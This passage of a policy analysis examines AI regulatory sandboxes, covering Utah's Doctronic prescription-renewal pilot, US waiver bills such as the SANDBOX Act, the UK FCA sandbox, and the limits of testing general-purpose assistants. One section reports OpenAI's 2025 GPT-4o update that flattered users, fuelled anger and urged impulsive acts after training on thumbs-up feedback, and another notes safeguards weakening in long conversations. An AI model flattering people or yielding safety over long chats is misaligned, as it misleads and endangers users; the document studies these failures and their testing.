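After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious incident. The Office also reported that Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the system, and rated the worst as a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found that people trying to misuse the system might be able to exploit some weaknesses, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

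The Office acknowledges that it does not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, though users and pharmacists have mentioned advantages such as service in several languages and at any hour. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, which includes being unable to afford the drug. An online renewal helps only some of the people who have this difficulty. To find out how many, the state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way, and see how many in each group were still taking the drug six months later.

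### Should the state have stopped the pilot?

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for an immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, they wrote, a patient can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

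They also objected that nobody had consulted them, and that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The Board's chair told the Associated Press that members had found out from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). This was a poor start, since the agreement promised to share the pilot's results with the state medical board.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch, that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The officials invited the Board to examine the data with them. In a footnote, they complained that the Board's members should have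 agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

The reply is convincing for the first phase, because while a doctor approves every renewal, Carol gets much the same protection as she would from other online clinics. But the Board was worried about what would happen when doctors stopped checking renewals first, and the state answered only that the system would have to prove safe before then.

The Board described how renewals ought to happen. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, points out that emailed renewal requests are unpaid work for doctors who are already overloaded, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions hardly change over the years. The Office noted that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of requests with little review of each. If that is what usually happens to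 Carol's request, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may be an improvement. The Office admits that there are few precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so nobody knows how often this happens.

Mello thought the pilot deserved serious analysis rather than rejection, and approved of the early review by doctors and the ban on other uses of patients' data. But her commentary, published in JAMA Health Forum in March, also criticised the thin evidence from before the launch and the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. She raised another drawback, which agreement rates don't measure. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other problems, so if Carol renews online, nobody may notice the lump on her neck. The agreement limits how many times she can renew before she has to see a clinician, in person or online.

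Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company gets a modest system accepted and then changes it substantially with less scrutiny than before. The agreement gives some protection by barring Doctronic from renewing drugs outside the list or offering services outside its proposal, but the Office's director can amend the proposal in writing.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, supported the Board's call for suspension in May. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the Board in June, after the state released its results. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to work by itself, and that the renewals on which doctors had wanted more information were a reason to keep doctors involved. It urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence that they were safe,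 effective and fair. Such evidence should cover the problems the system misses and the patients it wrongly refuses, as well as how often it agrees with a doctor.

This is a high standard, and renewals by doctors have probably never met it. But it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about the software, because a fault in it can affect everyone who uses it, while a careless doctor affects only their own patients.

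### Who pays if a renewal goes wrong?

The agreement preserved Carol's right to sue, but Doctronic tried to take much of it away in its terms of service. The company disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied that its service created a doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who pays $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200, a small fraction of the cost of a hospital stay.

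A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but an injured patient who read them could easily conclude that there was no point in finding a lawyer. The Office found the terms inconsistent with what the company was doing, because a system that issues prescriptions exercises the kind of judgement for which patients sue doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot. The state's slides for the Board later listed an update of the terms among the changes to the pilot.

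Even with better terms, it is unclear who is liable. The doctor who signs a prescription is usually liable for it. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. The insurance would help Carol only if a court found the company liable or the company agreed to pay.

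### What the critics changed

The memorandum also dealt with the drugs. Members of the state's boards of pharmacy and medicine had publicly questioned several of them, and the Office consulted clinical experts and proposed tighter rules:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.
- Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the system should ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the patient to a doctor. Patients should also see a doctor after about 90 days and have up-to-date blood tests on file.
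- The system should never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor by day 60 and every three months after that.
- Patients on chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and see a doctor at 90 days.

The last rule would probably catch Carol's low potassium, which neither the chatbot nor the reviewing doctor could have seen.

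A harder question was whether the system should need a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed to Carol, but her record might show that her kidneys are failing or that a hospital told her to stop taking the drug. The Office considered requiring either access to the record or a free online appointment, recommending these and recording why patients decline, or changing nothing. It chose to recommend them and record the reasons. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might shut out many of the people the pilot was meant to help.

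The Office defended this choice by arguing that records would add little safety, because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Two pages later in its memorandum, it asked for laboratory results before patients could renew clot-preventing drugs, and for a blood test for those on chlorthalidone. These requests partly undermine the argument, since the list evidently still contained several drugs for which the record matters. The Office's more persuasive argument was that pharmacists in Utah may already give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone, though it conceded that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know their history.

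According to the slides, the state then removed one drug, clarified the procedure for certain others, improved the requirements for medical records and started an independent evaluation. It also set up an advisory group of clinicians and researchers, including Mello, and a joint working group with the Board.

The live test did little to reveal these faults. Before the first patient logged in, anyone with the right training could have found flecainide on the list and the malpractice clause in the terms. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but flecainide was still on it. The Board's members could have caught it months earlier if the Office had shown them the agreement. The faults might have lasted much longer without publication, because outside critics needed to see the list to object to it.

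### From one pilot to a programme

Around August 2026, seven months after the launch was announced, Doctronic was still in its first phase. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the system, or the state had kept the doctors' checks longer than the agreement required. The independent evaluation had begun, but no results had appeared. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October. It allowed one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the Office granted the extension.

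In October the state announced three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The participants include University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), apparently in response to that criticism of the Doctronic pilot.

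A first prescription is riskier than a renewal. When Carol renews chlorthalidone, a doctor has already examined her and chosen the drug, and she has taken it without serious trouble. Neither is true for a teenager seeking a first prescription for acne.

Some products are even harder to test. Utah had earlier signed a mitigation agreement with ElizaChat, a company with a chatbot to support teenagers' mental health. The chatbot's replies are harder to check than a yes-or-no renewal decision, which a doctor can review in minutes, because a conversation with an unhappy 15-year-old has no single right answer. The teenager may also be harmed gradually, by talking to the chatbot every night for a year and no longer confiding in anyone else. Checking individual replies in three phases would be a poor way to test such a product. Testers would need to follow its teenage users over time and compare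 them with teenagers who did not use it.

In November the Office posted draft language for a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes three kinds of system: those that only assist a clinician, those that act first under an approved protocol, and those that treat patients without meaningful review. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for each patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's first phase could meet that definition, but its second and third could not, because a doctor reviews the output only afterwards or not at all. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims.

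## Should a company be excused from some rules while it tests?

Doctronic needed a waiver because Utah law did not let software authorise a prescription. Many companies that want to test AI do not need one, because what they plan to do is already legal if they do it properly. A regulator can supervise their tests without changing customers' legal rights, roughly as Britain's FCA does. Two bills in the US Congress would instead let companies ask to be excused from federal rules while they test.

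Suppose a lender that works in both countries uses an AI system to decide on small loans for people with little credit history. Ruth, who is 58 and has always paid cash, applies for a loan to repair her car, and the system turns her down. Her options depend partly on which kind of programme the lender has joined.

### Supervision with the customer's rights intact

The FCA offers help at several stages. Its Supercharged Sandbox, which it opened in 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power, data and technical support for early experiments. No customers take part, so the lender could find out whether its system works at all without risk to Ruth.

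The original regulatory sandbox is for live pilots. The FCA helps a firm work out which rules apply to it, and can give an unlicensed firm a licence that covers only the test. AI Live Testing, which also began in 2025, is for firms almost ready to use an AI system with the public that want help deciding how to evaluate it. The first participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, so this programme attracts established banks as well as start-ups.

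If Ruth applied in Britain during one of these live tests, the lender would owe her the same duties it owes any other customer. She could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order a firm to pay compensation. She would also be covered by any special safeguards the FCA had agreed with the lender, such as guaranteed refunds.

In Britain, the FCA can waive or change one of its own rules for a particular firm if the rule is unduly burdensome for that firm or fails to achieve its purpose. The waiver must not set back the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. The FCA can't waive an Act of Parliament.

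The FCA (2026) reported in November that 37% of this year's applications to the sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025, and that 64% had a retail element. About 70% of applications to the sandbox come from firms no more than two years old. These firms most need help with the rules, but they are also the least likely to have money left for compensation if a test goes badly, and Ruth's rights against a lender would be worth less if it went bankrupt.

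### What the SANDBOX Act would allow

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy run a national programme. Companies in any industry could ask the office's director for relief from federal agencies' rules and guidance to test AI products or offer them to consumers for a limited time.

The bill would let companies be excused from agencies' rules but not from Acts of Congress, which limits some waivers more than their critics suggest. For example, a federal rule requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains the same basic duty, so a lender with a waiver would still owe Ruth an explanation. But under the rule, "you did not reach the required score" isn't a good enough reason. Without the rule, Ruth might get that answer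 and have to argue in court about what the Act means by "specific".

To get a waiver, the lender would have to name the rule, describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweigh them. Under the bill, the benefits could be to consumers, but they could instead be new jobs, progress in AI or a more efficient business for the lender.

The director would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If the agency did not answer, the director would have to presume that it did not object and then "may proceed". Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* calls this automatic approval, though the bill's wording is a little less definite. The company must also sign an agreement on reducing the risks, normally with the agency, before a waiver takes effect. The bill leaves unclear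 what happens if an agency that never replied also declines to sign.

If the agency refused, the lender could appeal to the director, who could overrule the agency after deciding that the appeal addressed the agency's concerns. The director could also propose waivers without a company's request. If an agency rejected one, the director would answer the agency's objections in writing and then decide whether that answer was adequate. Once such a waiver was in force, any company could apply to use it.

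A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times. The director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. A product could therefore stay on the market under a test waiver for ten years.

In return, the company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, keep records and submit regular reports. It would also have to state publicly, for example on its website, that the product was still being tested and might not work as intended. But nobody would have to tell Ruth this directly or ask for her consent.

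The bill defines financial harm narrowly. The agency must consider any "risk of economic damage", which means a likelihood of "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". That covers a robot that drives into Ruth's fence, but may not cover a loan that costs her $600 too much. The agency could still treat such a loan as an unfair or deceptive practice.

The director's power to stop a test is also narrow. The bill lets the director revoke a waiver if the company breaks its agreement and doesn't fix the violation within 30 days. Suppose the lender follows its agreement, but its system refuses loans to many people who could easily repay them. The director has no clear power to end the waiver early unless the agreement provides for this. Utah, by contrast, can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time.

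### Two sandboxes in one cryptocurrency bill

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, usually called the CLARITY Act, is mainly about cryptocurrency, but Title V of the text that Senate Republicans released in July 2026 also contains two quite different testing programmes.

Under one proposal, two financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), would run a small sandbox for new technology, including AI. The proposal's limits are much tighter than those of the SANDBOX Act.

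| | SANDBOX Act | SEC–CFTC sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Any company with a US business, or plans to set one up | US firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in yearly revenue |
| What a waiver can cover | Federal agencies' rules and guidance in any field | Securities and commodities law, except anti-fraud law |
| Limit on size | No figure in the bill | $20 million of customers' money per firm, and 20 new projects a year for each regulator |
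| Longest possible test | 10 years | 3 years |
| If the regulator doesn't answer | The White House director may proceed after 90 days | The firm can apparently start after 180 business days |

Firms in the SEC–CFTC sandbox would also have to say at the start how they planned to leave it, for example by registering in the normal way. They would have to publish their applications, apart from confidential details, and report on their progress twice a year.

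The other programme would create "AI innovation labs" at the financial regulators. A bank or other regulated firm could ask for relief from a regulation to test a product that makes substantial use of AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), firms could start applying a year after the law passed. They would have to show that they were maintaining safeguards to protect consumers, preserve financial stability and prevent money laundering.

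The idea comes from earlier bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) was meant to let firms experiment "without expectation of enforcement actions". In the U.S. Senate version, a firm would name the regulation it wanted to avoid and propose an "alternative compliance strategy", another way to achieve the regulation's purpose. If the regulator insists on a good strategy, Ruth may lose very little. How much she loses therefore depends largely on how closely officials examine these proposals.

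Neither bill is law. The House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025 (JURIST, *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act*, 2026). On 15 September 2026, a motion to take it up in the Senate got 49 of the 60 votes it needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). That vote was on the whole bill, and most of the argument was about cryptocurrency, so it is a poor measure of support for the AI labs. The bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026), and in mid-November its supporters still hoped to pass it before the new Congress takes over in January (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

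The SANDBOX Act has made less progress. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *SANDBOX Act*, still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Do rules block safer products by accident?

Supporters of waivers point out that many rules are older than the products they now govern. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* argues that "outdated or inflexible" federal rules hold AI developers back.

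Regulators sometimes excuse companies from rules during testing. American safety rules require vehicles to have mirrors and a windscreen, which serve no purpose on a small driverless vehicle that delivers only groceries. A vehicle without them can be lighter and softer at the front, which is better for any pedestrian it hits. In 2020 the road safety regulator exempted the company Nuro from these requirements for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years.

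The example also supports the other side, because Nuro got its exemption under existing law, from the agency that wrote the rules. Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other organisations similarly argued, in a letter to Senate leaders opposing the AI labs, that exemptions are unnecessary because banks already use AI within the law for customer service, loan decisions, trading and risk management. Public Citizen adds that AI companies' record valuations show regulation is not holding them back.

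The point about valuations is weak because an industry can be very profitable while an outdated rule keeps one useful product off the market, and the company that suffers may be a little-known start-up. The point about existing AI in banks is better, but it shows only that most uses need no waiver.

The bigger problem is that the SANDBOX Act doesn't require a rule to be outdated. The lender could argue that giving Ruth detailed reasons is expensive and that dropping the rule would make its business more efficient. The agency could reject this argument, but it would have to do so in writing by the deadline, with an estimate of how likely the harm was, and the White House could then overrule it. *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, quotes the Abundance Institute, a think tank that praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators".

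There is a case for putting pressure on slow officials, since an agency that never answers can block a product without having to defend its decision. But a missed deadline need not mean approval. Congress could instead require the agency to explain the delay publicly, or let the company go to court for an answer. EU law also treats silence as consent for some live tests, but the company must still follow the rules for those tests, whereas under the SANDBOX Act an agency's silence could excuse the company from the rule.

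The Consumer Federation of America (2026) objects to Title V of the CLARITY Act because firms could get exemptions merely by claiming to be small businesses with "innovative" technology. The group points out that every technology was innovative once. Its complaint seems to be about the SEC–CFTC sandbox, which is where the size limits appear, but it overstates how easily firms could enter. A firm would have to show that it needed the relief, and regulators could refuse. The group is more convincing when it warns that the limits reward firms for staying small. A firm with 25 employees would have to leave the sandbox if it hired one more, even to handle customer complaints.

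### Can regulators learn without granting waivers?

Supporters also argue that regulators can't write good rules for products they have never seen in use. The Software & Information Industry Association, for example, praises the SANDBOX Act for creating a way to test products and release them safely.

Regulators learn a great deal from trials, but they can often run one without a waiver. The MHRA learned that one of TORTUS AI's guardrails did little in real consultations, and no patient lost any legal protection in the process. A waiver is necessary only when the law forbids the test, as in Utah, or when the test is meant to show what happens without a particular rule.

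Sometimes a company just needs to know what a rule means. *Learning from Practice* (2025), a report from CIPL, an industry-backed think tank on data policy, recommends cheaper tools than a sandbox for simple legal questions. Britain's data protection regulator, for instance, promises to answer new questions from innovators within 15 working days. CIPL also favours relief from enforcement "where appropriate", as part of a close dialogue between the company and its regulator.

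How much officials learn from a waiver depends on what they measure. Under the SANDBOX Act, companies would report how many consumers used the product, which incidents occurred and what they did to repair any harm. This information is useful, but the company collects it, and the bill requires neither an independent evaluator nor a comparison with customers who still have the rule's protection. If the lender reported that 3% of its borrowers had fallen behind on payments, Congress could not tell from that figure whether the waiver had helped or hurt them.

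### What the remaining law can do

The third premise of the case for waivers is that other laws still protect the customer. Cruz says the bill would give developers room while reducing risks to health and consumers. Under the bill, crimes outside the waiver remain punishable, and consumers keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages or a court order. The SEC–CFTC sandbox in the CLARITY Act leaves anti-fraud law and general consumer law in force, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Senate text preserves existing private rights to sue.

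Americans for Financial Reform and its allies nevertheless warn that people harmed by AI under a waiver would have "little to no path for redress". This overstates what the bills say, but it is closer to what would happen to most customers, because many federal rules can be enforced only by an agency. Once such a rule is waived, a customer may have no right to sue that the bill could preserve.

Suppose the lender has a waiver from a rule about checking its interest calculations, and an error adds $40 to each of 20,000 loans. Customers lose $800,000 in total, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $40, and many American loan contracts prevent customers from suing as a group. Normally an agency could order refunds and fine the lender for breaking the rule. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency could not use that rule to do either, as long as the lender was keeping to its agreement.

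The bill's clause protecting consumers' right to sue also covers only actual damages and court orders, not the fixed sums that some American consumer laws let customers claim without proving a loss. Those laws allow fixed sums because small losses are hard to prove and rarely worth a lawsuit.

The 78 organisations also fear that AI will amplify existing discrimination in lending. If the system refuses Ruth because people from her neighbourhood rarely have credit cards, she can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but she sees only her own refusal. A regulator that can compare thousands of decisions is much more likely to notice the pattern, so the right to sue does not fully make up for weakening the regulator's powers.

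The sponsors could fairly reply that the agency can write protections into the agreement, such as requiring the lender to refund errors automatically or to send in its decisions for checking every month. Ruth might then be better protected than the lender's ordinary customers. But the agency would find it harder to insist on these terms because the lender could appeal to a higher authority.

### From a temporary waiver to a permanent one

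The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) argues that the bill uses innovation as an excuse for broad federal deregulation. The bill's text gives this some support. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, but would not have to identify rules that had proved useful. The list would include every rule the programme had waived and every rule for which an agency had refused a waiver, with an explanation of why each should change.

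Congress could then vote on repeal under a fast procedure, with two hours of debate in the House. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to take up the repeal.

Some supporters see the bill much as its critics do, and like it for that reason. Americans for Tax Reform said it would help to list "every dumb rule standing in the way" and let Congress remove them quickly. Cruz makes the milder claim that regular reports would help Congress make better policy. Elected politicians would still have to vote for any repeal.

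Repealing a rule makes sense if a good trial shows that it protects nobody. But a trial with a thousand customers would probably miss a harm that affects one customer in 10,000, so two years without an incident would be a poor reason to repeal a rule meant to prevent that harm.

A waiver is easiest to defend when it covers one named rule that obstructs the test and the company has another way to achieve that rule's purpose. The agency that knows the rule should be able to refuse the waiver, and to stop the test as soon as customers start to get hurt. The SEC–CFTC sandbox comes closer to this than the SANDBOX Act, mostly because it is smaller and shorter.

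### Do financial sandboxes protect consumers?

Cruz's committee supports its case by pointing out that more than fifty countries have set up sandboxes for financial services. This shows that governments like them, but the best-known research hardly addresses whether they are good for customers.

Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, economists mostly at the Bank for International Settlements, studied the FCA's sandbox in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that had not entered, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. They suggest that entering the sandbox gives investors more information about a firm and reduces uncertainty about regulation.

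This is good evidence that sandboxes help young firms raise money. That money could also benefit customers if the firms spend it on better products. But investors look for a profit, and a lender may make one by quietly overcharging Ruth.

The FCA's recent figure has the same limitation. Its preliminary research suggests that about 71% of the firms that have been through the sandbox were still active in September 2026. Customers gain something when a firm survives, because a bankrupt one can't pay compensation. But the FCA is still working out whether these firms sell the products they tested.

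None of these figures measures whether customers lost less money, complained less or got compensation faster. To find out, researchers could compare complaints about firms that had been through the sandbox with complaints about similar firms that had not. If sandbox testing halved the rate of serious complaints from two per 1,000 customers to one, researchers would need about 23,500 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if complaints cluster in a few firms. A pilot with 500 customers would average about one serious complaint even without the improvement, so a regulator would have to combine the results of dozens of pilots to see the difference.

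Published complaints data are of limited help because the Financial Ombudsman Service names only businesses with dozens of cases in half a year, which leaves out most start-ups. The FCA could fill the gap by asking every admitted firm to report complaints, losses and refunds in the same form for two or three years after the test. It could also collect these figures from firms waiting to enter, so that researchers could compare the two groups.

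## Why does testing cover less of a general-purpose model?

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and a good pharmacist could go through the list in a few days and say what might go wrong with each one. Nobody can list every use of ChatGPT or Claude, which explain tenancy agreements, plan diets, comfort people after a divorce and tell voters when the polls close. Testers of the TORTUS note-taker could call some of its outputs out of scope because it was built for a defined task. A general assistant has few such limits, so its testers have to decide for themselves which uses matter.

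### Uses that come and go

Companies can at least look at how people use an assistant now, but that use can change within weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51% of American conversations in the Claude app were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day, a few weeks later, the figure was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A tester who had chosen cases in proportion to the earlier use would have devoted only about one in 200 to elections.

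In the earlier sample, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about one conversation in 10,000. But they were much more likely to want help with a decision in contests that get little attention, such as elections for judges. There is probably less reliable information online about those candidates, so a sample taken before release may include very few examples of a risky use.

Anthropic knew when the election would be, but other uses grow without being tied to a scheduled event. In spring 2025, OpenAI realised that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and it learned how much this mattered by releasing a bad update.

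### How a flattering update passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful ideas.

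OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the tests.

During one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The MHRA had the same worry about new features in Numan's coach.

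Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran a live A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

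OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work had not yet reached the people who approved updates. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

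Managers therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against a few experts' unease. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

That is fair, although experts probably feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out to be fine. A bigger user trial would not have helped. If people enjoy flattery, a trial that measures approval will record the fault as an improvement, and ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. Testers can use the rule of three to work out how many cases they need to find a rare harm, but only if they are counting that harm.

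OpenAI watched early use of the new version for two days. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model. In some cases, it planned to run an extra trial phase with volunteers who would give feedback. It also planned to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but the sycophancy tests were a response to harm that had already happened,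 and OpenAI says that its tests will not catch everything.

### Any question, in any words

Even for one known use, testers can ask only a few of an enormous number of possible questions, and their choice can largely decide the result. Several groups tested AI answers about elections before the American midterms of November 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI search by a group that works on election policy, reports that factual errors fell from 7–8% to none. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found errors in more than a third of answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) and *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) report results between these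 two.

| Source | Time of test | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | January–February 2026 | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI's study | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% of election answers |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 12% wrong or outdated, another 16% incomplete (in English) |
| Gardner | October 2026 | 13.9% wrong or outdated (voting logistics) |

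The groups tested different products and defined errors differently. In early 2026, States United asked routine questions about three states and counted as errors only statements it could show to be false. Under this definition, ChatGPT made no errors, even though it left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. At least 79 of the 402 answers in that round were only lists of links, which left little room for factual errors. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, chose states where election rules had changed or were in dispute, and they warn that their results describe these harder cases and not the country as a whole.

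They also asked every question in Spanish. Across the six models, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. Every model did worse in Spanish. A company that tested only in English would have missed this difference.

Suppose a tester wants to ask 20 questions about voting in each of 50 states, in ten languages, with five wordings in each language. That makes 50,000 questions. If a user then replies four times, and can choose from ten replies each time, there are 500 million possible conversations about voting alone. The tester can take a sample, but only from the languages, wordings and replies that somebody thought of.

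### Long conversations and stored memory

Most of those election tests sent one question and graded one answer. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages eventually give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This failure is particularly bad because someone in distress may well talk to a chatbot for hours.

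A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. By the hundredth message, a conversation with an unhappy user may look very little like the short exchanges in a safety test, which is probably part of the reason for the weakening. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a similar problem in ordinary tasks such as writing code. Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, mostly because the models became less consistent. The study did not measure safety, but the drop occurred without anyone trying to trick the models.

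That October, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that its latest models behaved as intended in more than 95% of a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But it also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

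Long conversations also take more work to test. At 200 words per answer, a thousand single answers come to 200,000 words, which a small team can read. A thousand conversations with a hundred answers each come to 20 million words, so the testers will need an AI grader, which may miss faults that build up slowly.

Stored memory extends the conversation further, because an assistant that remembers earlier chats can carry a misunderstanding from one month into the next. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. De la Fuente and colleagues sent each question without any earlier history, which makes the results easier to compare but unlike those a regular user would get. States United tested one Google account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. Google had changed the format of its answers by then, and every answer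 to that account was a list of links, so States United learned little about the effect of the history.

Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (The New York Times) that researchers on another project thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million AI responses about elections, suggested to Fortune (2025) that assistants should start with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation develop from there. This would also make testing easier, because a tester with a new account would see roughly the same first answer as someone with two years of stored chats.

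### Was the voting test a test of the right product?

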